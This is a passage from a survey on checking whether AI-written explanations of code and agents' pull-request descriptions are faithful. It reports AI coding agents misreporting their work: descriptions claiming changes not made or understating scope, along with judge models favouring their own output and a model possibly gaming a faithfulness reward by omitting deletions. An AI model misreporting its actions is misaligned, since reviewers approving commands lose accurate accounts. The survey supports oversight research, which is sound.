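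When GPT-3.5-turbo receives only scrambled tokens, it can do little except guess the topic from the names, and the guess may be sensible. ROUGE-L scored these guesses nearly as high as summaries of the working functions. It even scored them slightly above the 14.97 average for summaries of intact code with placeholder names, where the input showed everything the code did but lacked the words that the reference was likely to use. These scores therefore don't establish that the model fails to read code.

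Shen and colleagues similarly caution that summarization may reward words on the right topic without requiring accurate details, and that asking for a single sentence may strengthen this effect. They did not see a comparable pattern in other tasks. The experiment also covers only one model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and doesn't show how much of the intact code that model normally uses. Still, it shows that small differences in ROUGE-L are poor evidence about faithfulness.

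### Ratings by people

Researchers often check automatic scores against human ratings, usually from 1 to 5. Human ratings are more informative than word overlap, but they mix truth with other qualities. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* used separate ratings for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. Adequacy measures completeness, and none of the three ratings specifically covered false statements. Raters presumably took off points for falsehoods, but a 3 for adequacy could mean that a summary left something out or that it made something up.

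*Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* did include a rating for consistency with the code, but its raters then gave an overall score that also reflected readability, and the study used the average of those overall scores. The low mark for the step-by-step summary mentioned earlier shows that people can therefore mark an explanation down for being too detailed, even if the details are true and a reader might need them.

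Human raters also disagree with each other. *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks* (Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova, 2021) has the largest set of ratings, from 226 annotators. A later check of the data found that their agreement on content adequacy was only about 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also found that an improvement of less than two points on an automatic score did not reliably mean better summaries. With differences of up to five points, METEOR became reliable, but BLEU calculated over a whole collection did not.

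Robinson and Kummerfeld compared automatic scores with the overall quality ratings from that study, and with a separate set of ratings for similarity to the reference. These are some of the correlations:

| Score | Rated quality | Rated similarity to reference |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| BLEU | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| SIDE | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| voyage-code-3 (embedding) | 0.43 | 0.81 |
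| Claude, without the reference | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The best embedding score predicted similarity very well but quality only moderately well. SIDE, introduced in *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023), compares the summary with the code rather than with the reference. It was the worst of these scores at predicting similarity but better than BLEU at predicting quality. All the correlations with quality are probably too low, because no score can closely match ratings on which people disagree. Even a perfect correlation would only show that a score predicts what raters like.

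### Language models as judges

The last row of the table shows a newer approach, in which a language model is given the code and the summary and asked for a rating. Because the model has the code, it could in principle detect that "newer" should be "older".

Reviews of research on using language models as judges are fairly positive. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) calls the method particularly well suited to code summaries, and Farjana and colleagues list several studies in which the models' judgments agreed closely with people's. But results vary, and the most recent comparison is less encouraging.

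He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, had three models from 2026 rate 1,163 summaries that people had already rated. They compared each judge with the median human rating. As a baseline, they compared each person with the other people who had rated the same summary. Agreement on content adequacy was as follows, on the same scale as before:

| Judge | Java | Python |
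|---|---|---|
| A human rater | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The newer models were no better than GPT-4-turbo overall. Disagreement among the raters can't fully explain this, because the three newer models reached only 0.52 to 0.68 on summaries that every rater had scored the same. On summaries where all the raters disagreed, judges often seemed to do better than people, largely because of how He and colleagues had selected those summaries. They found a similar advantage when they put a human in the judge's place.

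GPT-5.2 noticed far more changes in code than GPT-4 did in Khatib and colleagues' experiment, so the lack of progress here may partly reflect what the ratings measure rather than a failure to improve at spotting false explanations. A judge would agree less with the raters if it noticed an error they had missed or had different standards for how much detail a summary needs.

Even when a judge is asked to rate only accuracy, its score may reflect a general impression. Robinson and Kummerfeld tried separate prompts for accuracy, adequacy and conciseness. The accuracy prompt asked about accuracy "independent of other factors", yet scores from the three prompts had almost the same correlation with human adequacy ratings (0.59, 0.60 and 0.59). When the prompt asked about conciseness, the judge's responses sometimes criticized incorrect information instead.

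Judge models may also overrate their own output, which matters for self-descriptions. The Claude model in the same study gave the highest rating to 92.7% of its own summaries. No one rated those summaries independently, so the ratings may be accurate. GPT-4-turbo showed no such bias when its ratings were compared with people's.

The clearest evidence on how well models judge truth comes from a related task, in which a model reads a description and a function and decides whether the function does what the description requires. Tests can check the model's decision. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, GPT-4-turbo accepted 50% of the faulty Java functions and 35% of the faulty Python ones, and rejected 28% of the working Java functions and 54% of the working Python ones. Its chance-corrected agreement with the tests was only 0.21 for Java and 0.10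 for Python, although it agreed moderately well with people's ratings of summaries.

Some of these mistakes occurred because descriptions were sometimes ambiguous or depended on code the model wasn't given. But the results hardly changed when the researchers removed functions that depended on outside code. GPT-4-turbo was better at detecting faults planted in functions it had already accepted, catching at least 88% of them. But it also reversed its judgement on about 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones after edits that didn't change their behaviour.

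Katzy and colleagues compared LLM judges with expert labels on code comments. The judges agreed with the experts more than any other automatic method did, but they were too critical overall and still missed many errors of meaning, most of which were hallucinations and stray code. Their verdicts were also inconsistent across languages. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) notes that judges of software are sensitive to the choice of model, the task format and the prompt wording. In Shi and colleagues' test on tool descriptions, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught far more mismatches when asked about inconsistency than when asked about consistency.

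## Automatic checks of explanations against code

A model asked for a verdict on a whole explanation has to find the claims, check each against the code and weigh the results in a single answer. Researchers have built checks that split up this work. Some turn the explanation into tests and run them, some check each name or sentence against the code, and some rebuild the code from the explanation.

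When a person has to approve a command, it matters whether a check can catch omissions in the command's description and whether it has to run the command. A check that runs the command causes its effects before the person has approved them, so it is usable only in a sandbox.

### Testing what the explanation claims

Kang and colleagues developed "document testing" after all nine existing predictors had failed on their labelled comments. A test is a short program that runs some code with a chosen input and checks the result. If a model writes tests from an explanation alone, the tests should pass more often when the explanation is true. The method has five steps:

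1. Collect the signature of the method (its name and inputs), the name of its class, the code that creates objects of that class, and some existing tests to imitate.
2. Give a model the explanation and the signature, and ask for testable claims in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]".
3. Ask the model for three tests of each claim.
4. Add the tests to the project and run them, ignoring any that don't compile.
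5. Count the passes and failures.

The model does not have access to the method's body. If it did, it might write tests that fit the code, and these would pass even if the explanation was false.

For example, the contradictory explanation of `get_backup_status` wrongly states that the function returns how many files are left. This implies that the function returns 3 when the folder holds ten files. A test of this claim creates ten files, runs the function, gets 10 and fails. A test with only three files would pass because the function then deletes nothing, so it helps to write several tests for each claim.

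In one case, GPT-3.5 wrote a comment saying that a method returns null (no value) if it doesn't recognize a column's name. When a test asked for a column called "UnknownCol", the method raised an exception instead. This result shows a developer which claim is wrong and how to reproduce the problem, which a low similarity score can't do.

### From test results to a probability

Tests are imperfect evidence. A badly written test can fail on a true explanation, and a false explanation can lead to tests that pass. Kang and colleagues handle this with Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence. Let p₁ be the share of tests that pass when the explanation is true, and p₂ the share that pass when it is false. The odds are the probability that the explanation is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each pass multiplies the odds by p₁ ÷ p₂, and each failure multiplies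 them by (1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₂):

odds after = odds before × (p₁ ÷ p₂)^passes × ((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₂))^failures

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of tests pass for true explanations and 60% for false ones, and that two explanations in three are true, so the odds start at 2 to 1. After five passes and one failure:

odds after = 2 × (0.8 ÷ 0.6)^5 × (0.2 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 2 × 4.21 × 0.5 ≈ 4.21

probability = 4.21 ÷ 5.21 ≈ 81%

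Six tests have raised the probability from 67% to 81%. A second failure would bring it back to about 68%. Even these modest changes are probably too large, because the formula treats every test as independent evidence, but three tests of the same claim tend to pass or fail together.

To rank explanations, only the relative weight of passes and failures matters. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

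log(odds after) = log(odds before) + passes × log(p₁ ÷ p₂) − failures × log((1 − p₂) ÷ (1 − p₁))

The starting odds are the same for every explanation, so they don't affect the ranking. Dropping them and dividing the rest by log(p₁ ÷ p₂) gives a simple score:

score = passes − w × failures

w = log((1 − p₂) ÷ (1 − p₁)) ÷ log(p₁ ÷ p₂)

With the illustrative values, w = log(2) ÷ log(1.33) ≈ 2.4, so one failure cancels about 2.4 passes. Kang and colleagues' paper inverts this ratio, which would make w about 0.42. This appears to be a mistake, because in the example a failure halves the odds and a pass raises them by only a third, so a failure must count for more than a pass.

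The slip did not affect their results, because they chose w by experiment instead of calculating it. They used 100 in the main tests and found that any value above 10 worked best. At 100, one failure outweighs any realistic number of passes. They suggest that high values work best because their labels count a comment as inaccurate if a single phrase in it is false. Tests of the comment's other claims will still pass, so a pass is weak evidence that the comment is accurate. The formula's assumption that all tests of a false explanation are equally likely to pass doesn't hold.

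### What document testing catches

GPT-3.5 (the January 2024 version) wrote both the comments and the tests. The score's ROC-AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so a randomly chosen accurate comment ranked above a randomly chosen inaccurate one about two times in three. For comments by StarCoder, a 2023 model, it was 0.63.

Kang and colleagues also tried using the score as a filter. One cut-off removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the correct ones. If a third of 300 comments are wrong, the filter has this effect:

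| | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| After filtering | 144 | 54 | 27% |

More than a quarter of the remaining comments were wrong, and 56 of the 102 rejected comments were correct. The tests check only behaviour, so these figures leave out comments that were wrong about a method's intended use or referred to something that doesn't exist. Including them would probably make the result somewhat worse.

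Some correct comments failed for reasons unrelated to their content. For one comment, nearly every test failed because of a data file that did not exist. Another comment warned that a method was no longer supported and might be removed in future. GPT-3.5 invented the claim that calling such a method has no effect, then wrote a test that failed because the method still worked. A stronger model would probably invent fewer claims, but it would still need the right files to run the tests.

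Document testing can't reliably catch an omission, because it tests only what the explanation contains. Every test of the `get_backup_status` explanation that omits the deletion could pass while the function deleted files in the background. The method also has to run the code, so it needs a sandbox to check a command that the user hasn't yet approved. A sandbox has a version of the missing-file problem, because the command may depend on data, accounts or network connections that exist only on the user's machine.

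### Tracing names back to the code

The Entity Tracing Framework (ETF), which Maharaj and colleagues built alongside their labelled dataset CodeSumEval, doesn't run anything. It imitates a programmer who checks documentation by finding each thing it mentions in the code:

1. A parser, a program that breaks code into its grammatical parts, lists the code's functions, variables and other named items.
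2. A language model lists the named items in the explanation, and a filter removes any that the model made up.
3. ETF matches the two lists. It flags every name that is in the explanation but not in the code, and treats the sentences containing it as unsupported.
4. For each name that does match, ETF collects the sentences that mention it. A model then judges whether they describe it correctly.
5. If ETF finds one wrong description, it marks the whole explanation as wrong.

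The false description of `getJobID` shows why both kinds of check are needed. The description mentions a "jobStatus" that appears nowhere in the code, so the matching step can flag it. It also mentions the job's ID, which passes that step because it does appear in the code. Only the later check of what the description says about the ID can reveal that the function never looks it up.

Maharaj and colleagues compared ETF with simply asking a model whether an explanation was wrong. They scored both methods by F1, which combines precision and recall, calculating it separately for wrong and correct explanations and averaging the two.

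| Model doing the checking | Asked directly | With ETF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.41 |

All six models date from 2023 to early 2025. GPT-4o improved greatly, but from an initial score of 0.28, which is worse than guessing. Since about 32% of the explanations were wrong, a coin toss would score about 0.48 and marking every explanation as wrong would score 0.24. Mistral-7B's results exactly match those of marking everything as wrong, and GPT-4o's initial results are close to that. A large part of GPT-4o's gain therefore came from no longer marking nearly every explanation as wrong.

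ETF with GPT-4o is still clearly better than random guessing. Judging by its reported precision and recall, it caught roughly seven in ten of the wrong explanations, and about four in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

Maharaj and colleagues describe two kinds of error, one of which they call a "creative summary". Mistral-7B explained a function by writing a longer version of its code, with names that weren't in the original. ETF flagged those names, even though such additions can be accurate. ETF may often flag accurate names, since between 9% and 20% of the names in the explanations had no match in the code, depending on the model, while the annotators marked only 3% of the descriptions incorrect.

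The other error occurs when an explanation changes the form of a name. CodeLlama-7B wrote "prepared statement" for `PreparedStatement`, a Java object that holds a database command ready to run. ETF can miss the ordinary English phrase, so it never checks the sentences that contain it. In this case, CodeLlama-7B wrote that the method executes the command, although the visible code only prepares and returns it. ETF could therefore miss a false statement about a side effect, which is more dangerous than a false alarm.

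ETF can't catch omissions either, because it checks only the names that the explanation mentions. It does have a list of every name in the code, so an extended version could report the names that the explanation never covers, such as `os.remove` in `get_backup_status`. Most of these would be unimportant variables, though, so the extension would also need to pick out calls that delete, send or change something.

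### Checking sentence by sentence

Bae and colleagues check whole sentences instead of names. Their system, ReFEree, has a model judge each sentence on names, data types, functionality and relevance, with definitions from the rest of the project to hand. The score is the share of these judgements that are favourable:

score = checks passed ÷ (4 × number of sentences)

When ReFEree used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, about 93% of its individual judgements matched the labels. Its overall scores had an average correlation with human ratings of 0.46 for Python and 0.48 for Java, compared with 0.40 and 0.41 for the best existing method. Without the definitions from elsewhere in the project, ReFEree's correlations fell to 0.40 for Python and 0.44 for Java.

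The 93% figure may not hold for ordinary explanations. Bae and colleagues had ChatGPT write the test explanations and include at least one false sentence in each. Language models also proposed the labels, which people then corrected. Planted errors of known types are probably easier to find than natural ones.

An average is also a poor summary for someone approving a command. A ten-sentence explanation gets 40 checks. If one sentence falsely states that a script leaves the user's files alone, and that sentence fails only the functionality check, the explanation still scores 39 out of 40. The individual verdicts would be much more useful because they show which sentence is wrong.

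ReFEree costs about $0.004 per explanation and doesn't run the code, so a tool could use it before every command. But it can't catch omissions, because it doesn't assess completeness.

Another possible signal is the confidence of the model that wrote the explanation, measured by the probability it assigned to each word. In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam tested such measures on descriptions of code edits. Single measures were weak detectors, but combinations worked better, and confidence was one of the useful components. Measuring confidence doesn't require running the code, but it can't reveal an omission, because a missing sentence has no words to measure.

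### Hallu-Eval, Hallu-Det and Hallu-Shield

Three linked tools for measuring, detecting and reducing false explanations were presented at the software engineering conference FSE in July 2026. Hallu-Eval, a human-labelled dataset, pairs ordinary code with altered versions that behave differently and were chosen to lead models into logic errors. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model from 2024, made errors in 17% of its explanations of the original code and 97% of its explanations of the altered code.

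That rise shows how badly a small model can explain code that departs from a familiar pattern, but the strongest current models probably do better. In the similar experiment by Khatib and colleagues, explanations by GPT-5.2 (December 2025) failed to reveal only 14.7% of the changes.

The detector Hallu-Det works in two stages. It first checks the named items in an explanation, much as ETF does, and settles the clear cases. For doubtful cases, it creates variants with the same meaning and uses them to confirm or reject the suspected error. The reasoning is presumably that a sound verdict is more likely than a lucky guess to stay the same when the wording changes. On explanations by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Hallu-Det reached an F1 of 0.95 and outperformed the other detectors tried on the same data.

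The second stage may explain part of its lead over ETF's 0.73, but the two scores come from very different collections. F1 for finding wrong explanations depends heavily on how many are wrong. A detector that simply flagged everything would get these scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

altered code, 97% wrong: 2 × 0.97 × 1 ÷ (0.97 + 1) ≈ 0.98

original code, 17% wrong: 2 × 0.17 × 1 ÷ (0.17 + 1) ≈ 0.29

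A score of 0.95 would therefore be excellent on the original code but unremarkable on the altered code. On an equal mix of the two, flagging every explanation would score 0.73. Maharaj and colleagues tested ETF only on natural errors, which affected about a third of their explanations, and their averaging method gives little credit for flagging every explanation. Hallu-Det's 0.95 and ETF's 0.73 therefore don't show that Hallu-Det would make far fewer mistakes on the same explanations.

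Hallu-Shield tries to prevent errors while the model is writing. It uses a separate "value model" to guide the explaining model towards more faithful wording, without retraining the explaining model. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a 2023 model, this reduced the share of explanations with errors from 66% to 59%. A language model acting as judge preferred the guided explanations in 71.5% of comparisons, and readers might also find them better, even though most still contained errors.

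Hallu-Det and Hallu-Shield both work on the text of the code and the explanation, so neither appears to need to run the code. Hallu-Det starts from what an explanation mentions, so it has the same difficulty with omissions as ETF. Hallu-Shield could in principle steer a model towards mentioning a side effect, but only if its value model had learned to score complete explanations higher.

### Rebuilding the code from the explanation

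Regeneration is the main automatic check that can catch omissions. A model recreates the code from the explanation alone, so the new program will probably lack whatever the explanation left out.

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, turned this into a general test of code models. A model describes a piece of code in at most 128 characters. The same model then writes the code again from that description, and the existing tests check whether the new version works.

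To allow for guesses from the function's name, Allamanis and colleagues also measured the success rate with an uninformative instruction in place of the description, and subtracted it:

lift = success rate with the description − success rate without it

On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, DeepSeek-Coder-33B (2023) rebuilt 40.2% of the functions from its own descriptions, a lift of 30.4 percentage points over the roughly 10% it would have rebuilt without them. PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, rebuilt 8.3% with a lift of −0.2 points, so its descriptions did not help.

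A low score is still hard to interpret, because either the explanation or the new code could be at fault. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (Arman and Molybog, 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash described 11 files from SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, and rebuilt them from the descriptions. On average, the rebuilt files passed 32% of the original tests. Four files scored zero every time, mostly because a mistake in the new file stopped it from loading, so no test could run. A single wrong line can cause this even when the explanation is good.

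In other failures, the description really had left something out, such as the exact text of an output or a rule that an object must never change. Arman and Molybog used a program to rewrite the instructions for the describing model and keep the versions that scored best. The improved instructions required exact constants, default values and the conditions for every exception and returned result. On two files not used in the search, the average score rose from 50% to 100%. Two files are weak evidence, but the result supports asking a model for specific kinds of fact instead of a general description.

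Rebuilding a program takes far more detail than approving it. Only one of the 11 files passed all its tests every time, and its description was 1.57 times as long as the code. Across the files, the ratio of description length to code length had a correlation of 0.88 with the score. Short explanations are therefore bound to do badly on this test, even if they contain the fact the reader needs. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) deliberately uses this loss of detail. It asks a model for a high-level description of a function, has the code rewritten from that description, and uses the differences from the original code as realistic faults for testing software.

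An unfaithful description can also help a model write the desired code. In one of Arman and Molybog's experiments, an access-control program checked its rules in the order they were supplied, though its programmers supposedly intended it to check them by priority. When a handwritten description gave the intended order, a small model added the desired feature in all four attempts. Documentation from an automatic tool correctly reported what the code did, so it was more faithful by the definition used here, but the model failed all four times when given it.

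### Comparing without running

Regeneration usually relies on running tests, which can miss a side effect, and a shell command normally has no tests. But a model can compare the original command with the regenerated one as text, without running either. The earlier example, `git stash -u && npm test; git stash drop`, came with the explanation "runs the tests on a clean tree". A model writing a command from that explanation would probably restore the developer's changes at the end with `git stash pop`. Comparing the two commands would expose the difference between `pop` and `drop`.

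This check would also raise false alarms, because two commands can look different and do the same thing. Another model could judge which differences matter, but the result would then depend on that model's judgement. *Clover* (2023), a system for checking that code, its description and its formal specification agree, has a step of this kind. GPT-4 writes a new description from the specification up to three times, and the check passes if any version means the same as the original description. Allowing several attempts keeps one clumsy rewording from failing the check, but it also gives a false description more chances to pass.

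Evidence from related tasks is mixed. *claimcheck* (2026) cites an experiment in which DeepSeek-V3 checked translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language. Translating the Lean back into English and comparing it with the original scored 0.65 on F1, while comparing the Lean directly with the original English scored 0.85. The extra translation probably introduced errors. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also cautions that a successful round trip doesn't always mean the first translation was right.

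That work offers an alternative that seems promising for finding omissions. It splits an English statement and its formal version into clauses, then checks whether each version covers the other's clauses. Applied to code explanations, one check would find claims that the code doesn't support, and the other would find effects that the explanation doesn't mention. Neither check requires running the code. However, the method deals with short conditions about a program, and splitting a whole script into a manageable list of effects is much harder.

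### Training models to explain accurately

Detectors check explanations after a model has learned to write them. Training could instead reward accurate explanations, but earlier work mostly had other aims. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), researchers used reinforcement learning (training by reward) for code summarization mainly to fix a mismatch between training and use. During training, a model predicted each word from the correct preceding words, but in use it had to predict from the words it had already generated. Fixing this mismatch can make descriptions read better without making them more accurate.

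Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried to tie explanations to verified facts. Their small models read code, wrote an explanation and then produced tags for properties such as how the running time grows with the size of the input. Extra training required the correct tags to be recoverable from the model's internal state while it processed the explanation. With 12 kinds of tag, they could be recovered with an average accuracy of 98.6%, compared with 28.6% without the extra training.

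The explanations were fluent but often wrong. Given selection sort, a standard method that repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item, one model produced the correct tags but wrote "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass". Its text also gave the wrong running time, although its tag gave the right one. Only about 18% of the explanations reviewed stated the right running time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

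This failure is less general than it sounds. Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the models on explanations that did not match the code, so the models were partly doing what they had learned to do. The models were also tiny by current standards. The one already trained on general text was GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Ananthula and Kumarappan did not try training on accurate explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that this would fail.

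The experiment shows that correct information inside a model, or even in tags beside the text, does not guarantee a correct explanation. Making the extra training term up to 10,000 times as strong did not improve the text. The term applied to the model's internal state and did not reward the words the model wrote. A coding agent might similarly label a command "high risk" and still describe it as a routine clean-up.

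Ananthula and Kumarappan propose basing the reward on the claims a model actually writes, as checked by a program. Any of the detectors above could in principle supply such a reward, though a model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. If the reward only penalized false claims, the model could also score well by writing less, for example by not mentioning a deletion it might describe wrongly. The reward would therefore have to include recall as well.

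## What coding agents say about the changes they made

Models wrote most of the explanations discussed so far for researchers' experiments. Coding agents also describe their work in everyday use, each time they submit a change to a project's maintainers. Anyone can compare such a description with the change itself.

Each commit, or saved version of a project, comes with a short note called a commit message. A diff lists the lines that differ between two versions, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one. This diff makes `get_backup_status` keep five files instead of three:

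```diff
-    for name in names[:-3]:
+    for name in names[:-5]:
```

A pull request asks a project's maintainers to accept, or merge, one or more commits. It has a title and a description, and if the diff is long, a reviewer may rely on the description to decide which parts to read closely. When an agent wrote both the code and the description, that decision depends on the agent's account of its own work.

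### Descriptions that don't match the diff

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents and flagged 406 (1.7%) whose messages were clearly inconsistent with the code. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub, and date from between December 2024 and July 2025, according to Pham and Ghaleb's *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). Gong and colleagues report results by agent, not by underlying model.

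| Agent | Requests | Flagged | Accepted if flagged | Accepted if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Some of these rates rest on very few cases. Claude Code had only two flagged requests, for example, and Devin had 11.

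Two annotators also sorted 432 partly or wholly inconsistent requests by type. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text. Copilot's inconsistent descriptions mostly claimed changes it had not made (74.0%), while Cursor's more often understated what it had done (52.8%).

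### How the measure works

Gong and colleagues did not check each statement against the code. They calculated a similarity score from three simpler signals:

similarity = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope signal measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code. The file-type signal measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, are among those that changed. The task-type signal measures whether the description's wording fits the request's label, such as "bug fix". A request counted as inconsistent if its total was below 0.61.

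Suppose an agent made the two-line change above and described it as "Keep five files instead of three and add tests", although the diff contains no test file. If the description scored 0 for file types and 1 for the other two signals, its total would be 0.60, just low enough for the measure to flag it. But "Keep three files instead of five", which reverses the change, would get the same score as the correct description because it has the same length, mentions the same kinds of file and suits the same task.

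Two of the researchers labelled 600 requests by hand to test the measure, which had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548. These figures imply that it found 23 of the 42 clearly misaligned requests in the sample and wrongly flagged eight other requests.

Gong and colleagues also compared embeddings of the description and the code. This method flagged 60% of the 23,247 requests. In the hand-labelled sample, only 8.3% of the requests it flagged were clearly misaligned, hardly more than the 7% in the whole sample. The 60% figure is therefore no better an estimate, but it shows how much the result depends on the method.

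The 1.7% is the share of requests that the measure flagged, not the share of descriptions that contain a false statement. The measure missed nearly half of the misaligned requests in the sample. If its precision and recall were the same for the full collection, about 2.4% of requests would be clearly misaligned. If unflagged requests were instead misaligned at the same rate as in the sample (19 of 569), the figure would be about 4.6%. The sample had an unusually large share of low-scoring requests, so the true figure is probably between the two.

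Even a corrected figure would leave out many false statements. Gong and colleagues counted partly misaligned requests as aligned when they calculated precision and recall, so a long, mostly accurate description with one false sentence could pass. But some flagged descriptions may be only vague or too short, not false. The share with at least one false statement is probably well above 1.7%, but this study can't show how far above.

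How the researchers found the inconsistent requests also affects the breakdown by type. Of the 974 requests they labelled by hand, 600 came from the sample and the measure had flagged the other 374. The measure gives most weight to files that a description mentions but the agent did not change, so it is more likely to flag descriptions that claim changes the agent did not make. The 45.4% figure therefore describes this set of cases and may not hold for all inconsistent descriptions.

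### Unfinished requests

Copilot's high rate may come largely from work it never finished. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, Copilot's agent opens a pull request with an empty first commit as soon as it receives a task, then adds its changes later. The agent also updates the description as it works, according to GitHub's launch announcement.

If the agent stopped early, the pull request could keep its first title even if the diff was empty. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025), the first title was the user's prompt until October 2025, which was after the period Gong and colleagues studied. A title such as "Add a dark theme" could therefore count as a false claim of completed work when it was only the user's instruction.

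Descriptions could also go out of date after a reviewer asked for changes. GitHub released a feature that keeps them current during review on 30 July 2025, at the end of the study period (*Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date*, 2025).

Gong and colleagues don't report how many flagged requests were empty or unfinished, but they advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or "I'm starting to work on it". Maintainers accepted only eight of Copilot's 234 flagged requests, which also suggests that many were not ready to merge.

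Copilot has a large effect on the overall acceptance rates because it produced 58% of the flagged requests. Without it, the figures in the table give acceptance rates of about 62% for flagged requests and 82% for the others, which shrinks the gap from 52 percentage points to 20.

Gong and colleagues still found a link between inconsistency and rejection after adjusting for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. This doesn't show that the descriptions caused the rejections, since unfinished work can lead to both a mismatched description and a rejection. Flagged requests also received fewer reviews on average (0.42, against 0.74 for the others) and fewer comments. If reviewers had spent a lot of time sorting out misleading descriptions, there would probably have been more discussion.

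### Similarity to the diff

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) reports a more favourable result from the same collection. It compares 24,014 merged requests by agents with 5,081 by people, measuring the similarity between description and diff with embeddings from CodeBERT, a network trained on code and text. The median similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people. Word overlap was close to zero for both groups, as expected when comparing English with code.

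A similarity of 0.94 is hard to interpret. Even the worst match among the agents' requests scored 0.72, and half of them scored between 0.91 and 0.96. Ogenrwot and Businge don't report how a description would score against an unrelated diff, so 0.94 could mean that the description is accurate or merely that both texts are about software.

Pham and Ghaleb studied single commits as well as whole pull requests, using samples of 647 pull requests by agents and 571 by people. To score a commit message, they had a small model write its own message from the diff and measured how similar the two were. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, also rated the agents' messages higher, with a median of 4 out of 10 compared with 2 for people's.

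Agents did slightly worse at describing whole requests, scoring 0.86 against 0.88. This score compares the description with the commit messages, not with the code, so an agent that made the same false claim in both would score well. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their scores may not fully capture factual correctness.

These results are compatible with those of Gong and colleagues. Neither similarity study counted false statements, and most descriptions can resemble their diffs even if a few per cent are badly wrong. Gong and colleagues' embedding test suggests that similarity is little help in finding the bad ones. Ogenrwot and Businge also included only merged requests, which would exclude most requests like those Gong and colleagues flagged, since maintainers rejected about 72% of them.

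Fluent descriptions can also affect a language model's judgement of the work behind them. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) compared 1,454 pull requests by agents with matched requests by people, looking for evidence that someone had checked each change. A model judged three kinds of evidence, and a fixed rule judged a fourth from the files alone. Agents appeared to do better on all four, but the difference on the rule-based measure was no longer clear after adjustment for size, linked issues and included tests. They concluded that the model's judgements partly reflected how the requests were presented. Their evidence is weak, however, because two human raters barely agreed on a reference sample (0.15, where 0 is chance).

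### Commit messages and review comments

Liu and colleagues had people check generated text directly. They trained three small models, CCT5 from 2023 and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B from 2024, to write commit messages and review comments. A review comment points out a problem in a change or suggests an improvement. For each model, annotators labelled 268 commit messages and 264 review comments:

| Model | Commit messages: hallucinated | Commit messages: unsure | Review comments: hallucinated | Review comments: unsure |
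|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCT5 | 19.5% | 5.6% | 47.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 16.4% | 46.2% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% | 15.3% | 42.8% | 43.2% |

Most hallucinated commit messages misrepresented the change. In one case, a model described a fix to a program called Nomad as being for "protocol version 3", but the new code applied only to versions below 3. A programmer looking for the cause of a fault in version 2 might skip that commit because of its message.

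The hallucination rates for review comments include more than false statements. About one in six comments by Llama and Qwen described the change instead of reviewing it, which counted as a hallucination even if the description was true. About a quarter of each model's comments conflicted with the code. In one of these, CCT5 recommended replacing the name `orderPathKey`, which did not appear in the change.

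The true rates could be higher, because the annotators could not decide about more than 40% of the review comments by Llama and Qwen. Many of these comments contained claims about code outside the diff. The annotators also needed a lot of discussion to settle the labels. In the second of two pilot rounds, agreement before discussion was only 0.56 for review comments and 0.38 for commit messages.

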